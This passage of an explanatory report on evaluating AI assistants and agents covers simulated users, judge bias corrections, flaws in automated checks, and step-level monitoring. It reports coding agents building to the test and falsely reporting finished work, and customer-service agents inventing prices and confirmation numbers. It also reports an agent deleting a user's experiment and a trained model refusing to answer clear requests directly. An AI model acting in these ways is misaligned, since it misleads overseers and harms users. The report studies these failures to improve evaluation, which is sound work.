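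Wu, Galley and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and tested it with 201 paid workers. Each worker wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing over at least eight turns with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Workers took the most time with the model instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". The trained model's improvement therefore came from learning which questions were worth asking as well as from asking more.

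The workers also rated the interaction every three turns. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of the trained model rose, so a tester who stopped early would have underestimated the difference.

This trial still measured opinions. The workers judged their own documents, and the reported results include no judgments from readers. The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it also failed to answer directly in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

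A tester needs a lot of computing to judge each response reliably from its continuations. In the customer list example, asking led to success 95% of the time and guessing 75% of the time. To make that 20-point gap twice its standard error, a tester would need about 24 continuations of each response. For a gap between 80% and 75%, the tester would need about 560. During training, a developer needs far fewer continuations per response, because errors in the rewards partly cancel out over thousands of examples.

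Recorded conversations can't replace the simulated user here. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a commentary on this work, points out that a log can't show how a user would have replied to a clarifying question the model never asked. It also notes that the real workers changed direction unexpectedly and expressed more emotion than the simulated users. The accuracy of the reward is therefore limited by how well the simulator predicts what people would do next.

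### Comparing whole conversations

Another way to give the judge more material is to wait until both conversations have ended before asking which was better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* develops an algorithm, called Multi-turn Preference Optimization, that trains a model on these judgments. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes several related methods, including one for agent tasks, that adapt the usual training on pairs of responses to pairs of complete trajectories.

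These methods test the model on its own history and let the judge see how early mistakes affected later turns. But the model is trained on a single verdict that covers every response in the conversation. If one ten-turn conversation beats another because of a good question in the second turn, training also reinforces the other nine responses, some of which may have been poor. Separating the good responses from the poor ones requires many more comparisons. Wu, Galley and colleagues similarly object that such training uses finished conversations without estimating the effect of each response.

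The judge still has to recognise a good conversation. If readers of the medical trial's conversations had rewarded chatbots for mentioning a relevant condition, training on their choices would have taught models to mention relevant conditions whether or not users took notice of them.

### Calibrating the simulated user

Hindsight and continued conversations usually depend on a simulated user, and Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators make an agent's work too easy. One remedy is to train the simulator on real users' messages.

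In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Some simulators were ordinary models instructed to act as users. Another was trained on users' messages in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original.

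| Simulated user during training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with 283 people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played after a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-played with a personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

WildBench gives the assistant a recorded conversation, and AI judges check its next response against a list. Because the conversation is recorded, the test leaves out the effect of the assistant's own earlier replies. This test ranked the assistants in the right order but exaggerated their gains. In tests with people, the assistant trained on a role-played user was not measurably better than the original, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

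A larger simulator trained on real messages helped, but using a larger model to role-play the user didn't clearly help. Assistants trained with role-played users did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired them with a different simulator. A developer without access to real users could therefore keep one simulator out of training and use it as a rough check on the assistant.

A simulator that writes like a person can still produce the wrong success rate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, distinguish fidelity (how closely simulated messages resemble real ones) from outcome calibration (whether the agent succeeds and fails as it does with people). Their method, CUE, turns a real conversation into numbers that capture the user's style and behaviour, then turns those numbers into written instructions for a simulator. They checked it against 483 of the conversations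 between people and a customer-service agent from the study by Zhou and colleagues. The agent had succeeded in 61% of them.

The table shows how many percentage points each simulator's success rate was from that figure. PPol develops personalities that make a simulator behave more realistically, and RealUserSim extracts such personalities from real conversations.

| Model playing the user | No personality | PPol | RealUserSim | CUE |
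|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

CUE greatly improved the forecast with Gemini, made no difference with GPT and made it worse with Llama. PPol had the largest error with all three models, although it scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour, which favours PPol because it uses the same categories that PPol optimises. Giving a simulator a personality can make it sound more human but can also make it give up too soon or forget its goal. A company that checks only the style of its simulated users may therefore choose the wrong simulator.

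Even the better forecasts were weak for individual conversations. With Gemini, CUE scored a macro-F1 of 0.62 against the real outcomes, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. All the conversations were with one agent, and Kantharuban and Mueller say studies with several are needed to find out whether calibration keeps agents ranked correctly.

Researchers can also calibrate a simulator by comparing its behaviour more directly with that of real users. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that simulates a conversation from a written profile of the user, compares it with the real one and rewrites the profile to fix the differences. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts behaviour into types and compares how common each type is among real users and 24 simulators.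 It finds large gaps, but a mixture of two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either alone.

Whatever the method, the final check needs people whose data the developer didn't use to build the simulator. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of coding agents that learn from corrections, tested its simulated user on 790 moments from the work of five other AI researchers. When a real person had corrected the agent, the simulator identified the preference behind the correction 67% of the time. Five AI researchers are a narrow sample, but the design is right. A stronger test would compare the success rates of at least two agents with simulated and real users, since a simulator can copy people's habits well and still favour one agent.

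### Adjusting the ratings afterwards

A tester can also correct for faults in the ratings after collecting them. Survey researchers often ask people how certain they are of each answer, then treat a hesitant "yes" as a "no". In one study of donations, people promised more than others actually gave, but the difference was no longer significant when only very certain promises were counted. Haghani and colleagues warn that researchers disagree about how to use these certainty scores and that a wrong method can increase the bias. Certainty scores would also help little in the television example, because a shopper who believes the chatbot has no reason to hesitate.

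A more reliable approach combines the survey with a smaller set of real choices. Surveys often measure fairly accurately how much people value one feature relative to another, but they are worse at predicting how many people will buy. Researchers can take the relative values from the survey and use the real choices to estimate the share of people who will buy. This approach suits AI ratings, which have also been better at ranking models than at predicting their success rates.

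The surrogate index, devised by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, extends this idea to outcomes that take a long time to arrive. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines it as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and background facts. For example, a company could use last year's records of a payroll assistant to fit a formula that takes users' ratings and how often they corrected the assistant, and predicts whether the payroll was right. When the company tests a new assistant, it could apply the formula to the first day's data instead of waiting for payday.

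The index has worked well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates of an effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real effect once they used more than the first month of data. Using raw short-term revenue to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data from Netflix to predict effects after 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but missed at least a fifth of the changes that those results would have justified launching. The overall agreement was probably high because many tests had no clear effect to find. Netflix also had an easier task than AI testers do, because it predicted a measure from earlier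 readings of the same measure. AI testers would have to predict an outcome such as a correct payroll from votes on single responses, which are much less similar to it.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must compare similar groups, the short-term measures must satisfy Prentice's condition, and the relation between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

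Hidden differences between users can violate these assumptions. Suppose experienced accountants rate the payroll assistant higher because they ask clearer questions, and they also catch more of its mistakes. In the old records, high ratings will go with correct payrolls partly because of the accountants' skill. If a new assistant wins higher ratings through flattery, the formula will predict more correct payrolls, even though users are no better at catching mistakes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead to overestimates. In the worst case, a change improves the short-term measure but harms the long-term one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

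### Adding the average error

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, relies on fewer assumptions because it checks the ratings against outcomes for the model under test. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the choice that it avoids. A small human sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while an automatic judge can rate thousands of responses and give a precise estimate that may be wrong. The method uses both:

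corrected estimate = average snapshot score in the large sample + average of (outcome − snapshot score) in the small sample

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 conversations an average score of 0.78. The company picks another 200 conversations at random and follows them until it knows whether the user succeeded. The judge gave these an average of 0.77, but only 0.64 of them succeeded. The average error is 0.64 − 0.77 = −0.13, so the corrected estimate is

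0.78 − 0.13 = 0.65

The correction removes the judge's bias, however large it is. The remaining uncertainty depends mainly on how much the judge's error varies between conversations. If the error's standard deviation is 0.40, the standard error is about 0.40 / √200 = 0.028, since the average over 10,000 conversations adds very little uncertainty. With the 200 outcomes alone, the standard deviation is 0.48, so the standard error is 0.48 / √200 = 0.034.

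The 10,000 ratings have therefore bought a small improvement. To reach the same precision from outcomes alone, the company would have had to follow 288 conversations instead of 200. Rearranging the sum shows why the gain is so small:

0.64 + (0.78 − 0.77) = 0.65

The estimate is based on the 200 outcomes, and the ratings only adjust it, since these 200 conversations seem to have gone slightly worse than the rest.

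If the ratings are poor enough, using them can make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the snapshot scores by a weight, λ, in both samples. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the outcomes alone. At λ = 0, the method ignores the ratings completely. With the best λ and a very large number of ratings, the benefit depends only on the correlation between ratings and outcomes:

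| Correlation between ratings and outcomes | Outcomes needed to match 200 outcomes plus ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.55 (roughly the example above) | 287 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A judge that predicts outcomes very well therefore saves a lot of work, but most evidence on snapshot ratings suggests weaker correlations, nearer the top of the table.

Comparing two models takes even more data. If the company follows 200 conversations with each, a gap of less than about 8 points between their corrected success rates could be chance. To detect a 3-point gap, it would need about 1,370 outcomes for each model. The method also gives only an average, so a developer can't use it to identify bad responses or find rare failures.

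The small sample has to be random, which is harder to achieve with outcomes than with ratings. Suppose the company asks users whether their payroll was right, and those whose payroll was wrong are half as likely to answer. If the true success rate is 64%, the rate among users who answer will be 78%. The judge's apparent error would almost disappear, and the company would wrongly conclude that its judge was accurate.

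The method also corrects ratings only towards what the small sample measures. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing number of studies that combine cheap AI judges with human feedback. If that feedback consists of votes on single responses, the result is a better estimate of how people would vote, which is still a snapshot judgment. According to the paper, most of these methods assume that testers choose what to label without looking at earlier votes. It extends the method to rankings where earlier votes determine which pair of models is compared next.

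### Why a correction expires

The judge's error can differ between models, so a correction measured on one model may not work for later ones. Suppose a company's second model has an average snapshot score of 0.80. With the first model's correction of −0.13, its estimated success rate is 0.67, slightly better than the first model's 0.65. But if the second model writes more persuasively when it is wrong, the judge may overrate it by 0.20, and its true success rate would be 0.60. The company would then choose the worse model if it relied on the old correction.

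Subtracting the same number from every model's score doesn't change how the models rank. A correction can fix a ranking only if the company measures each model's error separately.

Changes in users have a similar effect. If the payroll assistant's first users are accountants and its later users are owners of small firms, more of its mistakes will go unnoticed. The success rate might then fall even though the judge gives the same responses the same scores. New tools, a new harness or a new version of the judge could also change the error. Training on the ratings is especially likely to change it, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including responses the judge overrates.

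The correction therefore needs new outcomes after each important change, which take time to collect. If a company replaces its model every six weeks and needs four weeks to learn how the payrolls turned out, it will have a valid correction for only the last two weeks that each model is in use.

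## Measuring outcomes instead: what it adds and what it misses

A company that has to keep collecting outcomes to correct its ratings might drop the ratings and score only outcomes. It would have an agent do the payroll many times and count how often the totals are right, without having to work out how much each reply contributed.

A wrong guess that the agent corrects three steps later doesn't lower its outcome score, as long as the payroll comes out right. The score also captures the full effect of small differences per step that compound over a long run.

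The score also depends on how the user behaves. Wu and colleagues, who ran the eight-turn debugging benchmark, repeated 50 of its tasks with two kinds of simulated user. One always described the bug clearly and guessed its cause correctly. The other was often vague or mistaken, following patterns measured in real coding sessions. With the more realistic user, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, while Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. Fifty tasks are too few to be sure of these differences, but ratings of isolated replies don't measure how an agent copes with a user who blames the wrong part of the program.

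### Errors in the automatic check

Measuring outcomes still requires a way to decide whether a run succeeded. Benchmarks usually use a program that compares the agent's answer, or the final state of a website or database, with what the task's designer expected. The program's result substitutes for the judgment of someone who understands the task, so it can fail Prentice's condition just as a snapshot rating can. In the customer-service trial, for example, people judged runs that failed the database check successful about as often as runs that passed it.

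In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs in which agents used websites to shop, look things up or update office records. They compared the experts' verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own rules. The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. In total, the rules therefore passed about two runs for every three that the experts considered successful.

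An error of the same size for every agent would leave the ranking intact, but the size varied. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules scored Claude 24 points lower than the experts did but Qwen only 4 points lower, which cut Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to about 1. Both automatic methods also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. Qwen's lead over GPT-4o under the rules is about three tasks and could be due to chance, but a buyer who saw only the rule-based scores would have had no sign of a problem.

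Language models that judged whole runs often passed ones that had failed. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and even for the best one, about 30% of the runs it passed were failures. One judge passed an agent that had put a box of cereal in the shopping cart but never bought it. Another accepted an agent's false claim that it had applied a search filter. These judges date from early 2025, and newer ones are probably better.

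The best evidence suggests that automatic checks of code are too lenient. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, counts a patch (a proposed change to the code) as a success if it passes the project's tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

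Maintainers are an imperfect standard too. When they reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even then, approval rates were on average about 24 percentage points lower than test scores. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

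The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to the maintainer's comments, so some of the rejected patches would probably have been approved after one revision. METR doesn't conclude that test scores are useless for comparing models. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's *Notes* listed no update to the comparison in late November 2026.

Tests can also reject good code. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is that developers often write tests to validate one specific change and not every acceptable solution. Wu and colleagues let their AI judges propose a rewritten test when the original seemed to have rejected good code for this reason. For example, one agent's function for converting battery voltage to a percentage gave the right values but had a different name from the one in the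 original test. The rewritten test kept every expected value and ignored the name. The judges requested at least one rewrite in 14.6% of agent-task combinations, and about half of the requests succeeded.

Both kinds of error can be reduced. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised in code review, such as compatibility, into separate tests, and finds that many patches pass the ordinary tests but fail these. Such tests can only cover requirements that somebody has already thought of.

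### Agents that build what the test checks

The problem gets worse when an agent can run the check while it works. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library, a set of components that other programmers can put into their own software. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, which ran on a demonstration page. Each agent made nine attempts. In three, it had no access to the tests. In the other six, it could run them and see which failed, but couldn't read their code.

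Without access to the tests, all six attempts produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 attempts with access, one never ran the tests and passed 161, and the other 11 passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of those 11, the agent had built at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or resizing, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One attempt passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library, and the agent reported that the work was done.

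Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the resizing code in the libraries. One attempt still passed all 29 resizing tests, because its page never used the library. Another attempt, which had also passed all 29 before the change, then failed 12.

One attempt passed 221 tests but contained no library, so a customer who wanted one would have been better off with a library that passed 170. The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is. The tests were fair, since a correct library would have passed all of them. For the attempts without access, the researchers put each library into their own test page, and scoring every attempt that way would probably have revealed the missing libraries. A tester can reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of the agent's reach and by using the product as the customer would.

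### What the final result leaves out

An agent can reach a correct result through conduct that a company would not accept. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined customer-service runs on tau-bench and counted a success only if the agent had also followed company policy, described the policy and the customer's data correctly, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. GPT-5 judged whether each run met these conditions.

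| Agent | Shop, original score | Shop, stricter score | Airline, original score | Airline, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed the stricter test. In the shop, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the original score and trailed it by 11 on the stricter one. Mistral's agent often invented details such as prices and confirmation numbers, which the database check can't detect because they appear only in messages to the customer.

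Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had marked down and agreed with its verdict on about 95% of them. They didn't check the successes it had approved, so the judge may have missed some violations. The stricter score also counts an unanswered question the same as an unauthorised refund, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the agents did. It does show that two agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in how they treat customers.

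Disorderly work is a weaker reason to distrust a good result. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored the process behind 1,136 successful bug fixes and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent had, for example, repeated failed attempts or never tested its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% among eight models, and ranking by process instead of pass rate moved some models by five places. But the process score depends partly on how closely a run resembles other successful runs, and a correct fix is about as useful to the project however the agent found it. The process matters more if the agent's next job involves steps it can't undo.

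A final score also doesn't show why a model failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that coding agents had failed to fulfil. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had listed a test that later failed in the final check, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. An agent that ignores failing tests and one that never runs tests both score 0, though a developer would want to fix them differently.

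Finally, the score usually covers only what has happened to the person who set the task by the time the agent stops. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A measure of how quickly programmers finish their changes would include the gain but not the extra time their colleagues spend checking the work. The agent that deleted someone's experiment to free disk space is a more extreme case.

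### One run, one result

Outcomes are also expensive, because a run that takes an hour yields a single 1 or 0. Suppose one model succeeds 60% of the time and another 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs this many runs of each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula gives roughly 1,500 runs per model, or 3,000 in all. If each run takes a person half an hour, the comparison takes 1,500 hours. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed to about 730 tasks if their results have a correlation of 0.5. A large gap also takes far fewer runs to detect. For 60% against 80%, about 80 runs per model are enough.

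Pairwise votes are noisy too. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split takes about 780 votes at the same statistical power. But each vote takes only a minute, and website visitors vote for free.

Many published comparisons of agents use far too few runs. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), scores from single runs of SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 trajectories, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine full runs of a benchmark per agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the weaker system came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons based on three runs of each system, though the true differences were tiny. Repeating a benchmark reduces the effect of luck on its own tasks, but it can't show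 whether the same agent would lead on different ones.

### Judging single steps

Some failures are complete in a single step. A payment to an account that isn't on the approved list is a violation whatever happens next, and a monitor can block it before the money leaves. Judges find such actions most reliably when there is a written rule. In the customer-service runs, GPT-5 flagged 171 actions as disallowed, and in 155 of these cases the agent had taken an action that the task didn't call for. Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini a vaguer question, whether an agent had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and only about 7% of its warnings were right. GPT-4o mini is a much weaker judge, which may explain part of the difference, but the clinicians who rated crisis conversations also did better with specific questions.

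Judging each step can also show where errors occur, which makes these judgments useful for training. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites research on mathematics in which checking models trained with feedback on each step were better than those trained with feedback on the final answer. Single replies may be enough for a developer to quickly compare two versions of the same model, as OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations suggest.

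A judge can rate a single step after seeing what followed it. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) takes this approach with agents that operate a computer. A language model receives the whole trajectory and marks, for each step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step made progress.

A judge model's ratings of single actions change considerably when it can see the rest of the run. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) used a judge model to score 2,849 actions in 167 trajectories, first showing it only the earlier steps and then adding more and more of the later ones. When the judge could see the full trajectory, an action's rank among the steps changed by 3.3 places on average, in trajectories that averaged 17 steps. In one trajectory where the agent had to heat a mug, the judge first gave a low score to opening the microwave, raised it to 0.66 after seeing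 the agent heat the mug, and gave it 0.76 after seeing the whole trajectory.

These later ratings are closer to the advantage in the performance-difference lemma, because they account for consequences. But the advantage averages over everything that might have followed, while the judge sees only what did. Suppose the assistant that guesses what "remove the duplicates" means guesses correctly by luck. A judge who has read to the end will probably praise the guess, although asking would have succeeded more often. The judge may also excuse a reckless deletion that happened to do no damage. A tester looking for forbidden actions should therefore hide the ending from the judge, while one looking for the cause of a failure should show it.

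### How much evidence each purpose needs

The table gives the least evidence that would support each of four common uses.

| Purpose | Least evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | For chat models, pairwise votes, plus completed tasks for the models near the top. For agents, several runs on a shared set of tasks, with experts rechecking a sample of passes and failures. | A leaderboard only has to get the order right. Cheap scores often do so for models that are far apart, but they are least reliable among the leaders, and an automatic check can favour one agent. |
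| Training signal | Scores for the model's own trajectories, from checks that it can't run while it works, with penalties for forbidden steps and regular comparison with real outcomes. | Training strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the check wrongly rewards. |
| Release decision | Success rates with real users on the intended tasks, rates of misbehaviour in replayed conversations, and a limited release that follows users for several weeks. | The company needs to know how often the model fails, and a ranking can't show that. Users may also approve of a model that harms them later. |
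| Monitoring | Automatic checks of every step for forbidden actions, and a random sample of users followed until the outcome is known. | Rare failures appear only in large volumes of use. The sample shows whether the checks still work after the model, its tools or its users change. |
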